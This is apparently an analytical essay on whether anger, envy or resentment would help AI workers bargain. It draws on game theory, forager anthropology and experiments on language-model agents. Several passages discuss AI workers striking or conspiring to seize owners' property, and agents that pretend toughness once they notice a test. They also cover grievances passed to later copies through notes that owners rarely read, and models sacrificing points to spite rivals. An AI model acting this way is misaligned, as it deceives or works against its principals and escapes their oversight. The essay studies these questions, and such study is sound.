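Refusing breaks even when the chance $p$ that owners recognise a refuser equals the compliant worker's offer divided by the refuser's minimum. If compliant workers received 2, owners would have to recognise the refuser more than half the time for refusing to earn more. Mistaking compliant workers for refusers also raises the break-even chance. If owners did this one time in five, compliant workers would average 1.6, and refusing would earn more only when $p$ was above 0.4.

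Compliant workers would have good reason to encourage such mistakes by acting offended. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the workers that look ready to refuse really are. An owner who offers 4 to a worker that looks offended keeps 6 for certain. An owner who offers 1 keeps 9 if the worker is bluffing and nothing if it isn't, which averages $9(1-f)$. Offering 4 is better when $f$ is above a third, so bluffers can get the higher offer until they outnumber the genuine refusers by two to one.

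Suppose owners cannot tell workers apart. By the same sum, they offer everyone 4 while refusers make up more than a third of all workers, so compliant workers benefit from the refusers' presence as much as the refusers do. But now and then an owner offers 1 anyway, perhaps by mistake, and refusers fall slightly behind because only they turn it down. Their share of the workforce drifts down to a third. After that, owners offer everyone 1, the refusers earn nothing, and they soon disappear.

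### What the formal models add

Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a general way to study this problem in a 1992 paper on reciprocal behaviour in simple games. In their approach, preferences determine how players act, actions determine how much money they earn, and earnings determine which preferences spread. A player may therefore want something other than money and still earn more of it. They showed that a taste for punishing unfair treatment could survive this process if other players knew who had it.

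In *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (2000), Levent Koçkesen, Efe Ok and Rajiv Sethi identified a class of games in which players who care about being ahead of others as well as about their own earnings earn strictly more than players in the same game who care only about their own earnings. Suppose, for example, that two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each wants only profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose that one firm wants its own profit minus half its rival's, and the rival knows it. The envious firm makes about 5.1 units and earns about 17.6, while the rival cuts back to about 3.4 units and earns about 11.8.

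The result changes if the rival doesn't know the firm is envious. The rival goes on making 4 units, the envious firm makes 5, and the price drops to 3. The envious firm earns 15, less than the 16 it would have earned as an ordinary profit-seeker, but its rival earns only 12. Envy is therefore an advantage only if competition rewards high rank rather than high earnings. If both firms were envious and each knew the other was, each would earn only about 11.5.

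In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (2001), Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo found that when players cannot see one another's preferences, and meet in groups that are small compared with the whole population, selection tends to favour players who simply try to earn as much as they can. An envious player in such a population gives up money to reduce the earnings of the few rivals it meets, and so falls behind the many it never meets.

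*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, models randomly matched players who see each other's preferences always, never, or with some probability. If preferences are always visible, an outcome can last only if it is efficient, leaving no joint gains unused. If preferences are hidden, an outcome can last only if it is an equilibrium among players who want nothing but the material payoff. The first result mostly holds when preferences are almost always visible, and the second when they are almost never visible. Refusals destroy gains, so a population of visible refusers would do best if it rarely had to refuse, which is what the argument about anger requires.

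Reputation can reveal a preference that nobody can observe directly. In *Fairness versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (2000), the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which players copied whatever strategies earned the most. Offers and demands fell to low levels when proposers knew nothing about responders, but fair offers evolved when proposers could sometimes find out which deals a responder had accepted before.

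A reputation for refusing unfair offers could be worth more to AI workers than to people. A person who refuses builds a reputation only for themselves, but if buyers knew that a thousand workers were copies of the same original, they would learn about all thousand from one refusal. If one copy turned down an offer of 1, the group would lose 1 unit, but it would recover that loss if just one other copy then received 4 instead of 1. Buyers would learn from acceptances too, so one copy that accepted a low offer could lower the price for the rest.

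*Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand et al., 2013) shows that fairness can also evolve without reputation if there is enough random error. When players often copy others at random, some responders always demand high minimum offers. Suppose a proposer is splitting 10 and responders' minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 10. An offer of 1 is then accepted one time in ten and earns the proposer 0.9 on average, while an offer of 5 is accepted half the time and earns 2.5. Proposers do best by offering half, and once most offers are generous, a responder loses little by having a high minimum. This requires weak selection, so that luck often outweighs small differences in earnings. AI workers close to subsistence face strong selection, since even a small disadvantage soon eliminates a line of them. Random error therefore seems the least promising of these routes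 for them.

### Adding a rival who accepts 1

So far, the owner has had to deal with one worker or go without. Suppose a second worker can do the same job and will accept 1. The owner can meet the refuser's demand and keep 6, or hire the rival and keep 9, so he hires the rival. The refuser earns nothing, and being known to refuse low offers no longer helps it, because an owner who knows this hires the rival instead.

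Replacing the compliant rival with another refuser solves the problem only briefly. If both workers hold out for 4, each has an even chance of the job and earns 2 on average. But a worker that would accept 3.9 gets the job every time. The other can then lower its minimum to 3.8, and the minimums keep falling, as prices do when shops that sell the same thing undercut each other.

Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008), in *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, tested the effect of competition among responders with 238 students in Zurich. In each of 20 rounds, proposers divided 100 units with new partners. If more than one responder accepted, the computer picked one at random. The responder's average share was 42% with one responder, roughly 20% with two, and between 12 and 14% with five.

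Part of this drop would occur even if each responder behaved as before. If each refuses an offer half the time, five all refuse it only about 3% of the time. But Fischbacher and colleagues found that individual responders also refused less as competition increased. They asked each responder whether the rivals would accept, and the answers were the main explanation for this change. A responder who thinks somebody else will take a low offer expects that refusing it would let that person have the money without punishing the proposer.

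Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies the same thing. If even one responder has an $\alpha$ of zero, the proposer can offer nothing and get away with it, however strongly the others feel. If all the responders are equally averse to being behind and do not mind being ahead, the highest share that $m$ of them can hold out for is $\alpha/(m+2\alpha)$, provided that each compares itself with all the others as well as the proposer. For $\alpha = 2$ this gives:

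| Responders | Highest share they can hold out for | Out of a sum of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 33% | 3.33 |
| 5 | 22% | 2.22 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

Even these figures assume that every responder expects all the others to refuse. Copying makes both parts of the problem worse for AI workers, because it increases $m$ without limit and lets an owner create the one worker who accepts anything.

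In the economy of 1,000 AI workers and 10 owners, a single refusal would barely affect the owners. Each worker there earns 1 unit and adds 1 unit to total income, so if one stops working, total income falls by about 1. By the formula used in that example, the owners together lose about 0.3 of this, and the remaining 999 workers gain about 0.3 because there is slightly less competition for jobs. The worker gives up its whole income to reduce each owner's by about 0.03. Someone with $\alpha = 2$ would want to inflict at least 1.5 units of damage in return for giving up 1 unit. The refusal mostly benefits other workers, so it would make much more sense if they had all agreed to refuse together.

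Competition between owners has the opposite effect. When Fischbacher and colleagues let two proposers compete for one responder, the responder's average share rose to about 75%, with no need for anger. So a scarce worker does well and a worker that anyone can copy does badly, whether or not it is angry. Fairness makes the most difference between these extremes, where owner and worker both have something to lose by parting. An AI worker that had spent months learning one firm's business might be in that position, at least until the firm copied it.

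Fehr and Schmidt point out that competition makes fairness irrelevant only when none of the competitors can punish the other side by destroying some of the gains. An employee can do this by working less hard after being hired. A firm that pays as little as it can may get poor work, even if a hundred people wanted the job. Fischbacher and colleagues note that competition among workers had little effect on wages in experiments where the contract did not specify effort.

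For AI workers, the exception covers roughly the jobs whose output is hard to measure, where a grievance would last longest, as argued in the last section. A sense of unfairness could earn a worker better pay in those jobs, because the owner would rather pay more than wonder whether the worker was holding back.

### Whether AI workers need anger to commit themselves

Frank's argument relied on people's faces revealing their feelings. An AI worker has no face, but a buyer who could read its code might learn more than any face would reveal. A worker's program might contain an instruction to refuse any offer below 4. If buyers can read that instruction and know that nobody can change it before they make their offer, they will always know that the worker would refuse a lower offer, and anger would not make the refusal any more believable.

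The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a general version of this in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Players hand their decisions to programs that can read each other's code. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where two people each gain by betraying the other, a program can cooperate only if the other program is identical to itself. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by switching to one that betrays. Reading each other's code lets the programs cooperate more reliably than people who have to trust each other's character.

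A written rule can also be narrower than an emotion. It can apply to suppliers but not to the owner, which would give owners a tough negotiator that accepts its own pay. The rule would also not fade after a cooling-off period. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, found that people in Britain and the United States judged a refusal by a machine no less appropriate than the same refusal by a human.

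Today's AI systems don't contain instructions of this kind in a form that a buyer could check. They are neural networks whose dispositions are spread over billions of numbers that nobody can yet read as a list of rules. A buyer could instead test a copy by offering it 1, then 2, then 3, until it stops refusing. This would reveal the worker's minimum, though the worker might recognise the test and pretend to be tougher than it is. Testing could also hurt the worker, because a buyer who knows the exact minimum has no reason to offer more.

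The refusal must also bind whoever controls the worker. If an owner's agent refuses a supplier's profitable offer, the owner would like to replace it with a copy that accepts. A supplier who expects this will not improve the offer. The owner would need some way to prevent the swap, such as a contract with a heavy penalty, and then the contract would make the refusal believable, as anger does for people. A worker bargaining over its own pay has a harder problem because its owner may be able to remove the threat by retraining it or restoring a copy saved before it learned to refuse. A worker with the contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose could at least try to commit itself to refusing.

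Buyers can commit themselves too. If an owner's program offers 1 and can never offer more, a worker's visible refusal to accept less than 4 will not change the offer, and both will end up with nothing. Macé and colleagues note that spite may fail to influence others because they may already have made their own commitments, or may not know enough about the agent to fear it.

Even if emotion is unnecessary, training might produce something like it. A general dislike of small shares applies to any new deal, including those that the author of a rule would not have foreseen. Macé and colleagues suggest that a built-in desire to punish could be simpler for a system to learn than working out each time whether punishment would be worthwhile. Developers who train a negotiator by rewarding good deals could therefore unintentionally give it this general dislike, which might not be limited to suppliers.

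## The view that shared resentment holds coalitions together

An AI worker that stops work alone loses its whole income and costs the owners almost nothing. But if 500 of the 1,000 workers in the earlier example stopped at once, total income would fall from 1,429 units to about 880, and each of the 10 owners' incomes would fall from about 43 units to about 26. The owners would then have a reason to bargain. They receive 429 units in total when everyone works, which could raise each worker's pay by up to 0.43 units if shared among all 1,000.

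In such a strike, the 500 strikers earn nothing while the 500 who keep working earn 1.23 each, so every worker would rather let the others strike. Even if the strike succeeded, pay above the running cost would make copying profitable again, and competition from new copies would eliminate the gain unless the strikers could also prevent copying.

Shared resentment might hold a coalition of workers together. Resentment is directed at someone for a perceived wrong, so workers who share it know whom to oppose. A worker that complains openly shows the others that it will probably join a strike. And workers who are angry at an owner easily become angry at a worker that takes a striker's job, which makes defecting less attractive.

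Suppose a worker that joins a strike gains 0.4 units if enough others join and loses 1 unit if too few do. If it cares only about pay, it joins when it puts the chance of success above 71%. If it also values standing up to the owner at 0.3 units, whether or not the strike succeeds, it joins when it puts the chance above 50%. If it knows the others feel the same way, it expects them to be more willing to join too, and so it rates the chance of success higher.

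### Foragers who restrain the strong

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that people combined against the powerful for most of their history. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he wrote that humans, like other apes, tend to dominate one another when they can, and that nomadic hunter-gatherers stay equal only because the rest of the band restrains its most assertive members. Their methods include ridicule, criticism, ostracism and even execution, according to a review of the book in *American Scientist*. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), an earlier article by Boehm, describes this as followers dominating their leaders, guided by a shared disapproval of bossiness. On his account, humans lived more or less as equals until about 12,000 years ago, and societies with hereditary chiefs spread within the last 5,000 years or so.

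Boehm explained in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic* that a band needs gossip and near-unanimity before it can act against a bully. Members often go about in small parties, so a bully can pick on someone where nobody else sees it. Through gossip, people spread the story and compare accounts. The band then has to be close to unanimous, because if a bare majority punished a man and his allies defended him, the fight would do more damage than the original offence. Boehm also suggested that spears and clubs made rebellion safer, since a weaker man could kill a stronger one from a distance.

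Later evidence supports part of this. Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, analysed 666 observations from ethnographic records of four African hunter-gatherer groups. In the three groups that mostly use what they obtain soon after obtaining it, people formed morally united coalitions to suppress anyone who tried to rise above the rest. The fourth group, which invests more labour in projects that yield returns later, had fewer ways of keeping people equal.

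An economy built on shares, land and machines is much more like the fourth group. Thomson and colleagues chose African foragers partly because they are among the most egalitarian peoples known. Their first, wider search of hunter-gatherer records found more descriptions of hierarchy than of equality. They also cite other anthropologists who doubt that early humans were generally equal.

An idle owner is also an odd target for this kind of anger, because Boehm's foragers mainly objected to people who pushed others around, and an owner who lives on dividends gives no orders. But foragers also denounce people who are stingy with food, and an owner who keeps 43 units while workers live on 1 would look stingy.

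### Why a bystander would help

Confronting a bully is risky, and members of a band benefit even if they leave it to someone else. In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), the evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets worked out when helping could evolve despite this.

Gavrilets simulated groups whose members differ in strength. When one member finds something valuable, another may challenge for it, and each can fight or give way. The harm from losing a fight is two to eight times the benefit of the item. When losing is this harmful, weaker finders evolve to give up without a fight, and the strong end up with far more offspring. He then added a bystander who sees the dispute and may join the finder. The bystander gets no share of the item, so the fight itself can only harm it. Each bystander inherits a threshold for how favourable the odds must be before it joins,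 and selection can raise or lower that threshold.

A bystander gains because it competes with the bully for offspring. If individual $i$ has collected resources $R_i$, its share of the group's offspring is

$$w_i = \frac{R_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j R_j^{\beta}}$$

When $\beta$ is greater than 1, having twice as much brings more than twice the offspring. Suppose that $\beta$ is 2, everyone has 10 units, and a bully takes 5 from a victim. The bystander still has its 10 units, but its share of the offspring falls:

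| Group size | Bystander's share before | Share after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 28.6% | 14% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 100 | 1.000% | 0.995% | 0.5% |

So the bystander has a selfish reason to prevent the theft, and that reason is much stronger in a small group. In the simulations, helping evolved when groups were small, when individuals could judge one another's strength accurately, and when two allies together had about eight times the strength of an average member, far more than the sum of their individual strengths. There was much less bullying, though some continued. The result did not depend on kinship, reputation or returned favours.

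This model fits AI workers badly in two ways. First, a line of copies that reinvests its earnings grows roughly in proportion to them, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1. At that value, a bystander's share does not change when a bully robs someone else, so the bystander gains nothing by helping. Second, striking together adds little to each worker's power. In the example economy, the owners lose about 0.3 units when one worker is absent and about 165 when 500 are, or 0.33 per striker. The loss per striker would be higher if the strikers ran something that all other work depended on, such as the power supply.

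The model also includes thresholds but no feelings. Gavrilets speculated to NIMBioS (2012), his research institute, that helping a victim is also psychologically rewarding. That may be true of people, but his result does not depend on it.

Coalitions can also form against lower-ranking animals. *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution* (Ihara 2024) collects counts of coalitions among male primates. In the largest set, of 1,188 coalitions among one species of macaque, half united higher-ranking males against a lower-ranking one, and only 13% united lower-ranking males against a higher-ranking one. The two chimpanzee studies show the reverse, with 13 coalitions against a superior and 7 against an inferior, though the numbers are small.

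Ihara's models suggest that much depends on how allies divide what they win. Suppose three individuals with strengths of 6, 4 and 3 compete for a prize of 1, fighting costs nothing, and two allies fight with twice their combined strength. If allies split the prize equally, the individual with strength 4 expects about 0.43 from joining the strongest and 0.35 from joining the weakest. If they split it in proportion to strength, the figures are 0.35 and 0.40. The weak combine against the strong only when a strong ally would take too much. A rich owner can avoid this by being generous to a few workers, who would then do better siding with him than with the other 990 or so.

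### Choosing sides by what someone did

When a dispute begins, everyone else must decide whom to back, and each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. The psychologists DeScioli and Kurzban (2013) argue in *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* that moral condemnation evolved to solve this problem. If everyone backs the person of higher status, nobody has to fight, but high-status people can then exploit the rest. Bystanders can avoid both fighting and exploitation by siding against whoever did something wrong, since everyone can observe an act and the wrongdoer varies from one dispute to the next. DeScioli (2015) adds in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment* that this would explain why moral judgments depend so heavily on people's actions, even apart from the consequences they intended.

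For example, suppose an owner deletes a worker's savings. If half the other workers side with the owner and half with the victim, the quarrel harms both groups. A shared rule against taking what belongs to someone else leads them all to side with the victim.

If this theory is right, resentment is much more useful to a coalition than envy. An owner's wealth is the same every day, so it gives workers no particular moment to act and no reason to think that others will act then. A broken rule gives them both, but only if most workers already accept the rule. If they all accept that people may keep what they inherit, a worker that seizes an owner's shares is the wrongdoer, and bystanders will resent that worker instead of the owner.

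### What envy adds among humans

In *Support for redistribution is shaped by compassion, envy, and self-interest*, Sznycer, Lopez Seal and colleagues (2017) measured how much envy contributes to support for taking from the rich. They ran 13 studies with 6,024 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Israel, asking how compassionate and envious participants generally were and whether they expected to gain from higher taxes on the wealthy.

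Compassion, expected personal gain and envy all predicted support for redistribution in all four countries, but envy was the weakest predictor. On a common scale, compassion had a weight of 0.28 to 0.39, expected personal gain 0.18 to 0.30, and envy 0.10 to 0.14. Together they explained 13 to 28% of the differences in support between people.

In the American, British and Indian studies, participants also chose between two tax plans. In the American version, one plan would take an extra 10% of the richest 1%'s income and give the poor an additional $200 million a year. The other would take an extra 50% and give the poor only an additional $100 million a year. The researchers told participants that heavy taxes in earlier years had left the rich with less income to tax. Between 14% and 18% of participants preferred the plan that took more from the rich and gave less to the poor. Envy was the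 only reliable predictor of that choice, and each additional point on the five-point envy scale raised the odds by 23% in the United States, 43% in the United Kingdom and 47% in India. Compassion was the only reliable predictor of whether participants had given anything to the poor themselves.

Sznycer and colleagues read the tax choice as evidence of spite. The spite is mild, because the poor bear the cost rather than the person choosing. Some participants may also have doubted the researchers' explanation, or wanted the rich to have less political power.

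Researchers disagree about the role of envy. *Politics of Envy?* calls the evidence surprisingly inconclusive and argues that beliefs about meritocracy matter instead, while *Free to choose* treats compassion, envy and self-interest as predictors that later work has replicated. The meritocracy result would fit the coalition view quite well, since people who believe the rich did not earn their money have a reason to resent them. Sznycer and colleagues found that a taste for fairness had little or no effect, but they defined fairness as equal outcomes or as the same rules for everyone. They did not test whether people want rewards to match effort, the norm that an idle owner most clearly violates.

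Self-interest might be enough to hold a coalition of AI workers together. A worker that could gain 0.43 units from a successful strike does not need to be envious to want one. Envy would matter more after a strike had failed, when the workers could achieve nothing except hurting the owner.

### Why people leave the idle rich alone

Hanson thought coalitions against a rich minority would rarely form. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he pointed out that working people could already agree to rob or kill all retirees, or the idle rich, but don't. Organising such an attack takes substantial resources, so there would have to be enough victims to make it worthwhile. A first success would also make the next attack easier, and members of other minorities would have reason to fear being next. If the victims are well integrated into society, they hear about the plan early and retaliate against its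 proposers or suggest a different group to attack. He saw no more reason for robots to exterminate humans than for people today to exterminate everyone over 100 years old, as long as the robots grew powerful gradually and respected the law at each step.

One reader objected that there had been a great many attempted exterminations in the past 200 years. Hanson had partly allowed for this by writing, in a passage repeated from his 1994 essay, that violence is more common between groups that live apart or differ in culture, and that slaves and "other sharply segregated economic classes" have rebelled. He concluded that people should let uploads live, work, borrow and trade among them through the same institutions, and should not treat uploads as property or tax them especially heavily.

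AI workers at subsistence under today's law would fit that exception, since they could not own anything and every rich person they dealt with would be a different kind of being. The comparison with retirees also fails because no AI worker will ever become a human heir, whereas most working people have parents and expect to grow old, so they have good reasons to leave pensions alone.

The fear of being next is also weaker for a worker on subsistence pay, because it has no savings for anyone to take, but it does occupy hardware that others could take. If one large family of copies shut down 500 workers from other families, pay for the survivors would rise from 1 to 1.23 until copying brought it down again. Members of a small family might so prefer a law that protects everybody, including owners.

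The researcher Katja Grace, considering Hanson's view, asked whether the things that stop a majority from robbing a minority are general or peculiar to humans. She thought two of them were general. Anyone plotting the robbery risks punishment from the majority that upholds the law and has to recruit a new majority without being caught, and members of the new majority have to worry about the precedent they are setting. She thought compassion and conformity might be peculiar to humans, though she wasn't sure whether conformity would make robbery more or less likely. She suggested looking at how people treat groups they would not mind robbing, such as criminals or hated minorities. Her impression was that these groups usually fare better than they would without law, but she had not studied this closely.

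Copying might weaken even the general safeguards. A human plotter has to sound people out one at a time, and any of them might report him. A worker with a thousand identical copies can guess what they will do from what it would do itself, so if it is willing to join, it can expect the rest to be willing too. By the same reasoning, if it would report the plot, it can expect the others to do so as well. Grace noted that an obvious boundary between victims and plotters would also make the precedent less frightening, because people could expect the robbery to stop at that line. The line between humans and AIs is about as obvious as any. She thought a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures would make humans safer by blurring it.

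### Whether AIs would need resentment to combine

AI workers may have simpler ways to organise than through shared anger. Identical copies can cooperate simply because they recognise one another's code, and workers that exchange messages can agree on a target and count who will take part. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* models individuals who do little more than grow closer to those whose help turned out well and more distant from those whose help did not. Lasting alliances appear quite suddenly when these individuals interact often enough and their ties fade slowly.

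Agents might also act together without any grievance, because they all want the same thing, such as a higher score on a test they are taking. So an owner would have little reason to feel safe just because the agents felt no resentment.

Resentment would help more where workers are copied from different originals and plan something illegal. No court would enforce an agreement to seize an owner's property, and each worker would have to worry that another might sell the plan to the owners. Ten owners could together pay an informer ten times a worker's income if each gave up one worker's income, about 2% of what an owner receives. A worker that hates the owners is harder to bribe, so conspirators would want to recruit workers like that.

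Conspirators would also have to tell the workers who share their resentment from those who don't, and complaints are easy to imitate. An owner could train a copy to voice the grievance convincingly and report what it heard. Conspirators would learn more from what a worker had given up, such as a well-paid job it turned down because taking it would have meant replacing a striker.

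## The view that AI inherits grievance from human writing

AI models can write convincing worker complaints because people have written so many. People who hold this view think such complaints could shape what AI workers do, even if grievance doesn't help them win better pay or sustain a strike.

Developers first train a language model to predict how a text continues, using a large part of what people have published, including union pamphlets, novels about mill owners and online threads about bad managers. A model that can predict how a badly treated clerk would finish a letter has learned how such clerks reason and what they demand. The developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. This makes it less likely to write like an angry clerk, but it still can, and it may do so when its own situation resembles one that people have complained about.

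Competition could keep removing envious workers without ever eliminating them. Suppose owners replace their workers with a newly trained model every 100 rounds, and each new model starts with the same mix of calm and envious workers. If envy reduces output by 2%, the ratio of envious to calm workers falls to 13% of its starting value by the end of each cycle, then resets. Its average over time is about 43% of the starting value.

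But people have also written about loyal butlers, preached against envy and published admiring biographies of heirs. A model can imitate these too, so learning from human writing might just as easily produce a contented worker. The outcome depends on which circumstances lead a model to imitate the complaints, and researchers have begun to test this.

### Agents whose work the manager kept rejecting

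The idea for the best-known experiment came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some agents' mentions of Marxism had received wide support. According to Infobae's *La sociedad necesita una reestructuración radical* (2026), Jeremy Nguyen suggested that hard work without reward might be pushing the agents towards Marx. He and two other economists, Alex Imas and Andrew Hall, designed a test through direct messages.

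In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026) told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four, whose job was to summarise a technical document under strict rules. They ran 3,680 sessions with three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) and varied four factors independently.

The main difference between the agents' conditions was the work itself. For half the agents, the manager accepted the summary quickly and gave clear, specific feedback. For the other half, the manager rejected adequate summaries for five or six rounds, saying each time only that the work still didn't fully meet the rules.

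After the task, the researchers told the agents how credits had been divided among the four workers. Some learned that everyone had received the same. Others learned that pay was unequal because of performance, because of a coin flip, or because a system operated by a human had received more. The manager was respectful to half the agents and curt to the rest. The researchers also warned half the agents that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

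The researchers tested all 32 combinations of two kinds of work, four kinds of pay, two kinds of manager and two levels of threat. If they divided the sessions evenly, each combination had 115 sessions and each kind of pay had 920.

Each agent then answered a political survey on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The survey covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe their AIs. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion articles about their experience.

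Agents whose work the manager kept rejecting were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system. The shift was 2 to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. It was largest for the statement that society needs radical restructuring. In the tweets and articles, the words that most distinguished these agents from the others were "unionize" and "hierarchy".

The same model tends to give much the same answers each time, so a shift of 0.3 of a point is less trivial than it sounds. Researchers often divide a shift by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers vary. For Sonnet the result was 0.6, the largest of the three models. If its answers followed a bell curve, an agent from the rejected group would express less faith in the system than one from the other group about two times in three.

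Sonnet had begun as the least progressive of the three models, but after the repeated rejections it also became noticeably more favourable to redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality, and more inclined to say that AI companies should treat their models fairly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro showed none of these further changes.

### Why unequal pay made so little difference

Imas and colleagues found no big differences in the agents' attitudes according to how they were paid or how politely the manager spoke to them. This counts against reading the results as envy, because agents that learned they had lost a coin flip, or that the human-operated system had received more, had someone better off to envy. The repeated rejections changed attitudes even though they made nobody richer.

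Resentment of unequal pay doesn't explain the pay results much better. The researchers included pay set by coin flip because merit could not justify it, and such pay violates nearly any norm that ties reward to work. The agents seem to have objected to a process that gave them no reasons and no way to respond. One Claude agent, quoted in Futurism's *Being a Crappy Boss to AI Chatbots*, wrote that without a collective voice "'merit' becomes whatever management says it is".

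Several press accounts missed this. Futurism put the bad boss in its headline, although a curt manager made little difference. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) opened with mistreated agents complaining about inequality. Mint's *Can AI agents of the world unite?* took the experiment as support for Marx's claim that material conditions shape people's ideas, but the division of credits was also a material condition, and changing it had little effect. Infobae did report that overwork had mattered more than pay, and the Marginal Revolution blog post *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* quoted the finding.

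The pay test was weak, however. The agents went through five or six rounds of rejection but heard about pay only once, after the work was over. An AI worker at subsistence would depend on its pay to run the next day, but the researchers paid for these agents' computing regardless of their credits. The human-operated system was also a member of the team rather than an idle owner, and it received nowhere near 43 times a worker's pay. "No big differences" also leaves room for small ones, though with about 920 sessions for each kind of pay, a difference a quarter the size of Sonnet's shift should have been detectable across the three models together.

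Competition would probably remove the exact treatment that caused the shift. A manager who rejects adequate work five times pays for about six rounds of computing to get one summary, which nobody could afford for long at subsistence pay. Cheaper forms of the same experience could last, such as automated checks that return "failed" without explanation. These checks cost almost nothing to run, and AI workers that write code or process records would encounter them all day.

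Such a grievance could still extend to owners who do not work. After a manager rejected their work without explanation, the agents agreed more strongly that society as a whole needed restructuring, and Sonnet became more supportive of redistribution. An AI worker might therefore come to object to the owners' property because of its treatment at work, even if the size of their income had never bothered it.

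### Role-play and familiar stories

Imas and colleagues describe their agents as role-playing in a sense, and do not claim that they are conscious or hold genuine political beliefs. They cite work by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on how Claude takes on "personas" in different contexts. On this account, unexplained rejections put the model in a situation that frustrated people have often written about, and it responds as one of them would. In *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), Hall gives a more specific explanation, that models have learned from Reddit, where people complain about late-stage capitalism, and that thankless tasks may lead an agent to draw on those threads.

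Another explanation, which Infobae describes as the initial consensus about the Moltbook agents, is that models lean left because of the academic texts in their training data. A general lean cannot explain the result by itself, because it would affect both groups of agents and the experiment measured the difference between them. But it might explain why a frustrated agent talks about redistribution rather than, say, self-reliance.

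A commenter on the post took the role-play account further, arguing that human class consciousness rests on material interests, having a body and depending on a wage, and that none of these applied to the agents. In the commenter's view, the models recognised the pattern of a frustrated worker under a bad manager and completed it. The commenter also argued that the researchers had shown only that the agents' situation looks like that of human workers, and had then treated the two as equivalent.

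The objection is good against the experiment as it stands, but weaker against the scenario of AI workers living at subsistence. Workers that paid for their own hardware would depend on their wages and would have an interest in how income is divided. A model could then have a reason to complain, as well as the language of complaint it learned from human writing.

An experimenter could test how much of the shift comes from the familiar story by giving an agent the same rejections as error messages from a file system, with no mention of workers, managers or teams. If the agent's attitudes no longer shifted, the story would account for most of the effect, and an owner could avoid trouble by wording tasks differently. If they still shifted, rewording the tasks would not help.

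Imas and colleagues also found clear evidence that some agents had noticed they were in an experiment, based on what the agents wrote, and warn that this may limit how far the results apply to real work. An agent that has had its work rejected for no reason and is then asked about unions can easily guess what the researchers are looking for. Human volunteers who guess the purpose of a study often give the answers they think the researchers want, and a model trained to be helpful might do the same. It could also tone down its answers instead.

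The researchers published on Substack without peer review. According to Infobae, Imas defended this by saying the models and conclusions would be out of date by the time a journal printed them. That may be true, but it makes replication more important, and nobody appears to have published a replication. Developers have since released several newer versions of all three models. The researchers warn against drawing broad conclusions from one early study, since the three models responded differently.

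### Notes left for later copies

An agent normally forgets everything when a session ends, including any grievance it has acted out. But many agents now write notes about what they have learned and read them at the start of later sessions. Imas and colleagues ran a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions to test whether attitudes carry over through these notes.

Agents went through the same conditions as before. The researchers then asked each one to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance of itself that would be working in a different setting. The agents rarely mentioned politics in these notes but almost always described what the work had been like. New agents then did the easy version of the job, in which the manager accepts work quickly. Those whose predecessors had left notes about repeated rejection questioned the system more, on average, although their own work had gone smoothly.

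In one of the notes, Gemini 3 Pro told the reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and, if the new workplace offered no way to appeal, to guard against frustration and simply do the task. An owner who looked only at the next worker's output would see nothing wrong.

Notes could make grievance spread much faster than accidental software changes, which left only 5% of the population envious in the earlier calculation. If notes converted 1% of calm workers in each round, and envy still reduced output by 2%, half the population would end up envious. At a conversion rate of 2% or more, everyone would become envious, even though envious workers produce less. A single note can reach a thousand copies, so a rate of 1% is not far-fetched, but the follow-up does not show how often a note would have this effect in real work or how long the effect would last.

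Owners could read the notes and delete the complaints, but the researchers doubt that many would, because agents write the notes for other agents and companies have little reason to read them. They add that heavy filtering could also remove the advice that makes later workers better at the job. A filter that looked for political language would miss most of these notes.

### Giving up points to hold back a rival

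The overwork experiment measured opinions, while *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would lower its own score to keep a rival from getting ahead. The rivals were other AI models, so the results are better evidence about envy between AI workers than about envy of humans.

The researchers used eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each model chose one of four options that gave points to itself and to a rival. The researchers then told it that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and let it change its choice. Finally they told it which option the rival had supposedly picked, and let it change again. They used three tables of options and ran 896 conversations with each. The model's own points come first in each pair:

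| Option | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 9 |
| B | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| C | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −2 |
| D | −3, −5 | −1, −6 | −3, −4 |

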